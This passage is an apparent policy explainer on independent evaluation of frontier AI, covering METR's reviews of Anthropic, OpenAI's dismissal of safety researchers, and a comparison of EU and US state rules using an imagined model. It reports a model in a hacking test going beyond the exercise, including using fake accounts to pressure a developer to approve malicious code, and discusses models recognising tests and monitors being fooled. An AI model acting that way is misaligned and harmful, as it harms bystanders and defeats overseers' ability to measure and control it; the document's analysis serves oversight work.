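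One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, METR (2026) reported in June. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to beat the monitors. Testing a model alone could not have revealed the monitors' weakness, nor could an audit that only confirmed they were running.

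### METR's October review of Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models it had on 15 July, including unreleased ones. The section on misalignment bases this argument on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment.

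In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report, working solely from the company's internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none affected the conclusions.

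The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

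This agreement is much less reassuring than it first appears, because a case that rests on what a model can't do gets weaker as models become more capable. If Kestrel is safe only because it isn't capable enough to evade its monitors, its developer will need a new argument for Kestrel 2. Jurkovic and colleagues did not think the existing evidence on training and safeguards was strong enough to support that argument.

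The internal version also contained examples, left out of the public one by Anthropic, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have followed the same reasoning and been too optimistic. But the reviewers were still reading the company's own account, and had no independent way to find out what the internal version omitted.

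### Reading documents and testing models

METR had more evidence for its earlier reviews. In March, METR (2026) used its own measurements of Claude Opus 4.6, including how long a software task the model could complete, to assess Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk. In May, METR reviewed another report, on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development, and test results determined the review's conclusion.

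Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, based partly on a survey of how people used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse for it to prove much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests, that the model could not do the research in key fields.

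METR found a bad argument by reading the company's documents, and found by testing the model that the conclusion was right anyway. Testing alone would have shown that Opus 4.6 had limited ability, but not that the company was relying on a weak survey, which could mislead it about the next model. If METR had only read the report, it would probably have reached the wrong conclusion about Opus 4.6.

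A company sometimes learns more from preparing for a review than from the review itself. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. While collecting records for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

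### More access, more redactions

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had far more access to Anthropic than the October reviewers did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training figures, and could question the researchers who understood them. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research leaves less time to check each model before the next one arrives.

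Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or three times the earlier pace. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a rate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, and other reasonable assumptions gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and an evaluator who had relied only on interviews could have been badly misled.

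Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

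METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. This worry is legitimate, since a report meant to slow a dangerous race could otherwise speed it up. But as a result, METR writes, readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR could at least disclose where a redaction mattered.

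Even with this access, METR did not use the unreleased models itself or ask to do so. It worked from records and interviews. Deep access to a company can therefore still amount to a review of documents, though a much better informed one.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a more permanent role for METR, with "employee-like access" for a METR team. It said that evaluators should have expertise, own no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

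METR's six-person team has company computers and desks. The team can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. These terms are clearly better than those of the October review. However, Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

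Already in September, when Anthropic first promised such access, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it was not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

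The point about withdrawal is hard to dispute, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. Ending it would attract bad publicity, but that is weak protection in a crisis, when a company may have the most to hide. The objection about social ties is also fair, but strict rules against such ties would exclude many of the few people who know how to evaluate frontier models, because they have worked or lived with the people who build them. METR has also repeatedly published unflattering conclusions about Anthropic's evidence, which counts somewhat in its favor.

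### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public in early October 2026. OpenAI first said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

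The researchers gave a different account. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

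OpenAI denied this. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe what they had shared.

The two accounts conflict only in part. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the evaluator had no right to see, but a company could also use a vague confidentiality rule to punish an employee who was too frank. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were.

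The effect on evaluators could be much the same in either case. The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. An engineer questioned by METR may now ask a lawyer before answering, or leave out the awkward part, and METR would have no way of knowing what was missing. This would matter most in investigations of incidents, where the people who were present often know things that were never written down.

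A developer could help both sides by telling its staff in writing what they may share with a named evaluator and agreeing not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Whistleblower protections wouldn't cover most conversations with an evaluator, because they aren't reports of wrongdoing. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a legal right to question staff, which would make them less dependent on a company's goodwill, but frightened employees might still say little.

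### Models that recognize a test

Some limits would remain even with a fully cooperative developer. A model may behave well during an evaluation because it has recognized the evaluation.

In a 2026 test, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

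Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why. The newer models may have behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized that they were being tested, and the test scores would look the same in both cases. Improved training would make customers safer, but a model that behaved well because it recognized the test might still do what Mythos 5 did when used in a real company.

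If a model can recognize tests, an evaluation could greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose Kestrel would misbehave in 10 percent of real situations of a certain kind, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and never misbehaves in those. An evaluator would then see misbehavior in about 1 percent of runs, a tenth of the true rate, and would have a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of seeing none in 100 runs. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 1 percent.

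Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but this can be dangerous. UK AISI used to give models internet access by default in its hacking tests and no longer does. A test without internet access is safer for bystanders but probably easier for a model to recognize. Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may attack a system it would otherwise have left alone. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it.

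In its August risk report, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Cotra, who writes about AI risk, raises a related worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that training may simply teach models to do well on the published tests of alignment. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a stronger reason to distrust good results than to oppose requiring evaluations, because a bad result, like Mythos 5's, is informative even if the methods are crude.

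### Too little time, or results that come too late

A short testing period, like a limit on requests, makes rare dangers easy to miss. Suppose an evaluator can run the hospital scenario ten times a day, and Kestrel does something catastrophic once in a hundred runs. The evaluator has a 61 percent chance of never seeing it in five business days, and a 13 percent chance in the Code's 20. The longer period also gives evaluators time to notice that a test is broken, which in practice matters more than the extra runs.

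But developers rarely leave a model unchanged for the four weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version an evaluator receives at the start may differ too much from the one customers get. The developer could freeze the model, which would delay the release, or let the evaluator repeat the most important tests on the final version. A rule that specified only the number of days of access would not require the developer to do either.

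Thorough reviews take even longer. METR's work on Anthropic's research speed took eleven weeks. METR published its verdict on the models of 15 July on 5 November, nearly four months later, and by then Anthropic had released newer models.

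## December 2026: Where the two regimes agree and differ

EU rules on outside evaluation mainly concern what a frontier model can do, while the only enacted US mandate, the Illinois audit, concerns whether the developer obeys the law and keeps its promises. The table compares the Illinois audit with the EU's two routes, the Code of Practice and the Commission's own evaluations. The last column shows the evaluations approved by the Massachusetts Senate, which are still a proposal.

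| | EU Code of Practice | Commission evaluation | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act | Statute | Statute | Bill passed by one chamber |
| Developers covered | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Any developer of a general-purpose model; investigations of systemic risk cover only the top category | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Same as Illinois |
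| Subject | The model, for each systemic risk | The model, to check compliance or investigate systemic risk | The company's compliance with its framework and the related section of the law | The models' catastrophic risks and the developer's own risk report |
| Examiner | Evaluators chosen by the developer | AI Office staff or experts appointed by the Commission | An auditor chosen and paid by the developer | Evaluators chosen and normally paid by the developer |
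| Timing | Before release, with later updates | Whenever one of two legal grounds applies | Every year from 2028 | At least every 120 days from 2027 |
| Access | "Appropriate" access, including the version with the fewest safeguards | Up to everything the developer's employees can reach, including the weights | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | "Reasonably necessary" materials, the most capable models, and answers to questions |
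| Independence | No financial, operational or management dependence | The Commission weighs shared owners, staff and recent contracts | No financial interest on either side; no payment tied to results | As in the Code, plus a written certification to the attorney general |
| Publication | Report to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | None required | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Evaluator publishes a redacted report within 30 days |
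| Sanction | None in the Code itself; fines for breaking the AI Act | Fines up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher; orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Lawsuit by the attorney general |

### What the rules have in common

Both the Code and the Illinois law require developers to write a safety framework and follow it. For CSIS, a Washington think tank, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compared nine sets of rules and commitments, including six state bills, the Code and the voluntary promises AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. They found four measures in all nine: a safety framework, some publication of it, a risk assessment, and steps to reduce the risks.

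The two regimes agree less on publication than that list suggests. Large developers in the three US states must put their frameworks on their websites, but may redact parts of them. A signatory to the Code gives its framework to the AI Office and has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk (METR, 2026). If the developer of Kestrel, the imagined model from earlier sections, did business only in Europe, the public might never see its framework.

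Both regimes concentrate on a small number of developers and cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over a model. Both also address the risks that an evaluator is too close to the developer or leaks its secrets. The Code and Illinois test evaluators for conflicts of interest but let the developer choose among those who pass. Every column of the table includes confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets.

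CSIS argues that the rules are similar because they evolved together, often with the same people involved, and it doubts that the similarities come from Europe exporting its rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold of 10^26 operations that most state bills copied, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark. Yoshua Bengio backed California's SB 1047 before helping lead work on the Code. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the California report that called for independent verification, was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. The same few companies commented on drafts on both continents.

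Those companies' existing practices also help explain the similarity. CSIS observes that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. If two legislatures each write the leading developers' existing practices into law, their laws will be similar even if the legislatures disagree about what developers should do.

### Examining the model or the company

An Illinois auditor could clear a company with a dangerous model if the company's framework allowed the danger. Evaluators working under the Code would report what the model could do, and the developer would have to explain to the AI Office why that risk was acceptable.

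Conversely, suppose Kestrel is too weak to threaten any hospital, but its developer skips half the tests it promised, and the head of safety learns about product launches from the news. The Code's outside evaluators would find the model harmless, and they might never hear about the skipped tests because their job is to test the model. The Illinois auditor should report both failures. The company is no danger today, but it would be badly prepared if its next model were dangerous.

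The EU therefore lacks the regular outside check on the company that Illinois will have. The AI Office can check a company's conduct itself, but it has few staff to do so. The closest EU equivalent to the Illinois audit is in the Digital Services Act, which, as the law firm Cooley points out, requires independent audits of companies that run very large online platforms and search engines.

The distinction between evaluating a model and evaluating a company isn't always clear. The AI Office can test a model to find out whether the company has obeyed the AI Act. In Illinois, the law firm Cooley tells clients to expect an audit that involves judgments about model safety and whether safeguards work, but the evaluator METR calls the audit procedural because it checks whether a developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe.

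METR's reading is closer to the law, which does not require the auditor to assess a model's safety. Cooley could still be right about some audits, because the auditor must assess internal controls, and a strict auditor might ask for evidence that a safeguard works before accepting that the company controls it properly. A developer preparing for 2028 would be wise to plan for Cooley's reading.

### Which regime is stricter?

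Illinois imposes a firmer duty than the EU to use outside evaluators. It will require every large frontier developer to undergo an independent audit. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but lets them use their own staff. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats this EU duty as the minimum standard for compelling a developer to show that it has tested its model, and notes that even this duty does not require a third party. The Code calls for outside evaluators, with two exceptions, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed it.

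CSIS suggests that some state legislators may be more comfortable with aggressive rules than EU policymakers are. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found California's SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. But Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, and legislators in California and New York later deleted audit requirements from its successors. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would also require an audit, and CSIS thinks legislators might remove or soften that requirement too.

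The maximum penalties, however, are much larger in Europe. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be €600 million, around 200 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. A developer that used no outside evaluators could therefore be fined far more in Europe, if the AI Office found the developer's own tests inadequate, than in Illinois for skipping an audit. The European rules also apply already, while the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

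### Who can stop a model?

Only the European Commission can demand access to a frontier model, test it, and keep it off the market. In Illinois, an unfavorable audit can lead only to a fine.

From January 2027, Illinois law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. According to the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contact people, and does not address whether its models are safe. A developer operating without one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, a small sum for a large developer.

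The US federal government has shown that it can restrict a model quickly, but it did not base the restriction on a public evaluation system. According to CSIS, it issued an export control directive in June 2026 that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such a control does not prevent US citizens from misusing a model. The White House had also considered a government review of the most capable models before release, but the order it issued that month set up only a voluntary arrangement.

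The Commission's powers are also unusual compared with those of governments outside the United States. In Britain, Japan and Canada, the government builds its own ability to test models and developers take part by agreement, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Officials there can't force a developer to change a model in response to a test result. The US federal testing institute works in much the same way.

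So far, though, the Commission's advantage is mostly theoretical. It has not announced any evaluations of its own, and Illinois has not yet had an audit, so there are no results to compare. A regulator that rarely uses its powers might achieve less than an audit that takes place every year.

### More models and more kinds of harm

CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that about 18 models had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and that three of those had also passed the American threshold of 10^26. CSIS inferred that the state rules would reach only OpenAI and xAI. That is probably an undercount, because developers rarely publish their training totals, but the EU's lower threshold still covers more models.

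The American revenue test widens the gap between the two regimes. Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. If it offers the model in the EU, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. In Illinois, the start-up would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need an auditor.

The lists of risks also differ beyond the three they share. The Code adds harmful manipulation and, where relevant, threats to fundamental rights. If Kestrel were exceptionally good at persuading people not to vote, a Code signatory would normally need outside evaluators to test for that ability. In Illinois, using the model this way would not count as a catastrophic risk because it would not kill anyone or destroy property. The developer could leave it out of the framework, and the auditor would have no reason to look for it.

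In a smaller disaster, too, the American reporting rules are narrower but faster. Suppose a criminal directs Kestrel step by step in an attack on a hospital, and one patient dies. According to METR's comparison, the Code gives a developer ten days to report a death. Illinois would probably require no report, because the attack would fall far short of the threshold of more than 50 people and the model would not have escaped anyone's control. If Kestrel had escaped control and caused the death by itself, the developer would have only 72 hours to report it in Illinois, and still ten days in Europe.

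Whether broader coverage is better depends partly on whether enough qualified evaluators are available. Each additional risk needs evaluators who understand it, and good ones are scarce. People can also agree more easily on a death toll than on whether a model has harmed fundamental rights. But audits under a law limited to casualties and property damage will miss other harms to voters or minorities, even if the auditors do their job well.

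### Are the two regimes converging?

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) makes the boldest case for convergence, arguing that the laws of California, New York and Illinois together move US regulation toward "a legal construct comparable to the EU's AI Act". In its account, both sides define a product, decide who is responsible for it, have someone check it before sale, and require reports when something goes wrong. The center even considers the American approach more onerous, because an independent third party does the checking, whereas the EU accepts the manufacturer's own declaration.

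The comparison is less useful for frontier models than it sounds, because neither half describes the rules on outside evaluation that a frontier developer faces today. The European half relies mainly on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the center concedes that general-purpose AI doesn't fit this pattern well. The American half relies heavily on the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which its sponsors have since replaced with a narrower bill.

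*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. According to the paper, the EU regulates AI as a product, with checks before sale, while the United States regulates conduct, with enforcement afterwards. It also cites the legal scholars Kaminski and Selbst, who call the AI Act a "legal exoskeleton" with no American counterpart.

The contrast between European checks before release and American checks afterward is also sharper for high-risk systems than for frontier models. A developer can sell a general-purpose model in Europe without first getting a certificate, and Illinois requires a transparency report no later than a model's release. But the contrast holds fairly well for outside evaluation. Under the Code, evaluators normally test a model before customers get it, while an Illinois auditor reviews what the company has already done.

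CSIS summarizes its findings as "convergence on the how, divergence on the what". Its conclusion carries more weight than the other two because it compares the frontier rules provision by provision. The "how" covers safety frameworks, transparency, and assessing and reducing risks, but CSIS found no clear agreement on third-party evaluation. State bills treated it inconsistently, and companies in Europe complained that the Code's version went beyond the AI Act.

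Cooley focuses more on where the rules are heading. It sees a shift from making companies describe their safety practices to making them prove that those practices work, and thinks the Illinois audit "may be less of an outlier than it initially appears". Its examples, besides the Digital Services Act, are the EU's rules for high-risk systems and a law in Vietnam that requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI. These examples show that legislators increasingly want independent checks, but not that they agree on what a frontier AI evaluator should check.

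A practical test of convergence is whether one government accepts compliance with another's rules. A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026 would have let a developer with a suitable safety protocol meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules in the EU's Code. Illinois passed a different bill, which recognizes only federal rules as equivalent to its own and adds its duties to those in other laws. Legislators may not have objected to the EU's rules in particular.

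Other countries have not converged on the European model either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that none of the twenty middle powers it sampled had adopted the EU's category of general-purpose AI models by name. Most of those that borrowed from the AI Act took its rules for high-risk systems.

The EU and the American states do require similar documents about similar dangers, which gives a company a reason to use the same safety practices everywhere. CSET doubts that developers will build separate models for different places just to avoid the AI Act, because training a model costs so much. A safeguard added for European customers could therefore protect Americans as well. However, the laws have converged much less on what an outsider must find out.

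### What Massachusetts would change

The Massachusetts Senate amendment would narrow the gap where it is widest, by having outsiders assess how dangerous a company's models are.

In some ways it would go further than the Code. It would be binding, so Meta could not avoid it by refusing to sign. It has no exception for a model that resembles a safe one, or for a developer that looks for an evaluator and finds none. The evaluator would have to publish a report, whereas Europeans may see only the developer's summary, or nothing. Every evaluation would have to cover how far the models can automate AI research, which the Code does not list separately among the four risks every developer must consider.

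Other parts of the proposal are weaker. Evaluations could take place after a model's release, and the amendment recommends no minimum time for testing. It would still not cover manipulation or fundamental rights, and no state official could test or withdraw a model.

Because the amendment also includes a yearly compliance audit, one outside party would check whether Kestrel's developer had kept its commitments and another would assess whether the model was dangerous. Neither the EU's Code nor any US law now in force requires both.

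## One developer under both regimes

Suppose the American developer of Kestrel, the imagined model from earlier sections, has $2 billion in annual revenue and trained Kestrel with 3 × 10^26 operations. It releases the model in Europe and the United States on 15 March 2028. Kestrel is above both training thresholds, and the company counts as a large frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and doesn't qualify for either exception to outside evaluation. Suppose also that Congress has not overridden the state laws by then.

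### A calendar for 2028

The Massachusetts dates apply only if the Senate's proposal becomes law and the developer times its first evaluation of the year to coincide with the tests for Europe. The Illinois audit has no fixed completion date, so 1 November is only an example.

| Date | What the developer does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Has a safety framework on its website and must hire an auditor during the year | Illinois |
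| February | Gives outside evaluators at least 20 business days with Kestrel | EU Code |
| 29 February | Receives the first of three risk evaluations | Massachusetts (proposal) |
| By 1 March | Approves the framework that covers Kestrel | EU Code |
| By 8 March | Gives the AI Office the unredacted framework | EU Code |
| By 15 March | Publishes a transparency report | California, New York, Illinois |
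| By 15 March | Gives the AI Office its model report, or an interim version | EU Code |
| By 5 April | Delivers the full model report if it sent an interim one | EU Code |
| 28 June | Receives the second risk evaluation | Massachusetts (proposal) |
| By 15 September | Updates the model report, unless an exception applies | EU Code |
| 26 October | Receives the third risk evaluation | Massachusetts (proposal) |
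| 1 November | Receives the audit report | Illinois |
| By 1 December | Publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report | Illinois |
| By 15 March 2029 | Reviews whether its framework is adequate and whether it followed it | EU Code |

The developer also sends each of the three states a summary of any risk assessments from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It may have to approve its European framework well before March, because Samwald and colleagues also require approval within four weeks of the developer notifying the Commission that the model poses systemic risk.

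The developer's schedule is tightest in the two weeks before the release. If the evaluators report on 29 February that Kestrel takes over the simulated hospital network in half of its attempts, the developer has 15 days to add safeguards, test them and explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. If it can't, the Code requires it to postpone the release. Illinois law would not require a delay. The Illinois auditor would look at the records months later, and the public would read the result almost nine months after the launch.

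Suppose that in June Kestrel escapes a customer's control, shuts down a hospital network and injures a patient. New York and Illinois usually require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the Code, the developer has five days to report a serious cyberattack, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The developer may not know on the first day how bad the damage is, so it would have to prepare for the shortest deadline.

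### Sixty million dollars or one million

If the developer skipped its first Illinois audit, the state could fine it up to $1 million. If it broke the AI Act, for example by testing Kestrel badly, the Commission could fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or $60 million. Being based in the United States would not exempt it, because the Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

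The two maximum fines are for different violations. Skipping outside tests doesn't automatically break the AI Act, so the developer would not necessarily face a $60 million fine. If the developer broke a promise in a framework it had published for all three states, each state could fine it up to $1 million, or up to $3 million in total. The combined maximum for a later violation would be $7 million, because New York and Illinois raise their maximums to $3 million each.

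An order keeping Kestrel off the EU market could cost the company more than any of these fines. If European customers who use Kestrel provided a quarter of the company's revenue, or $500 million a year, it would lose more than $60 million in sales in just over six weeks. The company therefore has a much stronger financial reason to satisfy the AI Office than to satisfy its Illinois auditor.

### Using the same work twice

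The developer can reuse the February tests most widely. For the AI Office, it must report all relevant results and include at least five randomly chosen examples of Kestrel's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It can then summarize the same results in its transparency report. One document can serve California, New York and Illinois, though only Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable. The developer could leave out its tests for harmful manipulation, which the state laws don't cover.

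The tests could also supply much of the evidence for the February evaluation in Massachusetts. The same evaluator might qualify for both, because the proposal uses the Code's test of independence. But the evaluator would have to do extra work on the automation of AI research and on the developer's risk report. In June and October, it would need new evidence if Kestrel or its safeguards had changed.

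The Illinois audit would not satisfy the Code's rule on outside evaluators, because that rule requires outsiders to evaluate the model and the auditor would only read the records of someone else's tests. A report delivered in November would also come too late for a March release.

The audit could still help with the annual review of the framework. The Code requires the developer to identify and explain any occasions when it did not follow its framework, and an Illinois auditor would already have looked for many of these lapses. The Code also calls for "external assurance as appropriate" to reassure the company's board about its risk management, and names third-party auditors as possible providers. But the developer must also review whether its framework is adequate for the models it expects to have over the next 12 months, which the Illinois auditor has no duty to judge.

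Skadden suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. For Kestrel's developer, a trial in the autumn of 2027 might also reveal missing test records or an unworkable schedule before the outside evaluators arrived in February.

### Does any law accept compliance with another?

Each of the three state laws lets a developer follow federal rules instead of its own, but only if the state has designated those rules as suitable. None accepts compliance with the EU's rules or another state's law as a substitute.

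- **California.** A designated federal standard can replace only the section on incident reporting, according to the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The standard's reporting rules must be at least substantially equivalent to California's. The developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports.
- **New York.** The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a similar provision, also limited to incident reports. A developer that uses it must send New York a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities.
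- **Illinois.** A designated federal standard can replace the developer's duties under the whole Act, but only if it requires equivalent audits too.

California's provision may be easier to use than it sounds, because a federal guidance document is enough. A federal agency could publish suitable guidance on incident reports without waiting for Congress, and California could then designate it. The Illinois provision also mentions guidance documents, but guidance usually can't force a company to hire an auditor, so developers will probably need a new federal statute before they can use it.

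All three laws describe their duties as "cumulative" with those under other laws. A developer can therefore reuse a document that meets both sets of requirements, but it can't argue that satisfying the AI Office excuses it from complying with Illinois law.

The EU's rules are a little more flexible. The Code's recitals allow developers to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects, but a US state law is not an international standard. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could submit an Illinois audit as part of its evidence of compliance, but the AI Office would decide what the audit proved.

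### One framework or two

The developer must also decide whether to write one safety framework for both regimes or a separate one for each. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois similar enough to form a de facto national standard. In *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Cooley also considers a single approach to California and New York feasible, but warns that New York's new office could add its own requirements. Including Europe is harder, because the Code calls for more detail and covers more risks.

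| | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Catastrophic risks | Four named systemic risks, and any others the developer identifies |
| Risk thresholds | Describe how the company sets and uses them | For the four named risks, define measurable levels, including at least one the model has not reached |
| Forecasts | None required | Estimate when a model will exceed the highest level reached so far |
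| Outside evaluators | Describe the company's approach to using them | Use them before release, unless an exception applies |
| Changes | Publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it |
| Readers | The public, with redactions | The AI Office, without redactions |

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a combined framework might look like. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imagined developer, drawing mainly on the Code and partly on common features of companies' safety policies. One threshold covers a model that succeeds half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities, monitor how they use it and ban criminals.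 Kestrel's developer could use this text in both Europe and Illinois.

A developer that used METR's draft framework would have to rewrite the part on weapons. METR's threshold is help with chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. The state laws apply above 50 deaths or serious injuries and also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. METR left out radiological weapons because it expects them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons because the materials are extremely hard to get. Those judgments may be reasonable, but a developer that copied them would have no threshold for some of the risks the state laws cover. METR doesn't present its draft as an ideal framework, and it left sections for each company to complete.

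A combined framework would also make some of the Code's voluntary commitments enforceable in the United States, because the states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Promises about harmful manipulation might be an exception, since the state laws define a framework as procedures for managing catastrophic risks.

A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to write a short public framework for the states and a longer confidential one for the AI Office. The company would then risk fewer fines, and the public would learn less about its safety practices. But employees would have to work with two sets of rules. If the public framework described Kestrel's monitoring as continuous and the confidential one allowed interruptions, the company might also have made a statement that is misleading under state law.

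### When one job counts against the next

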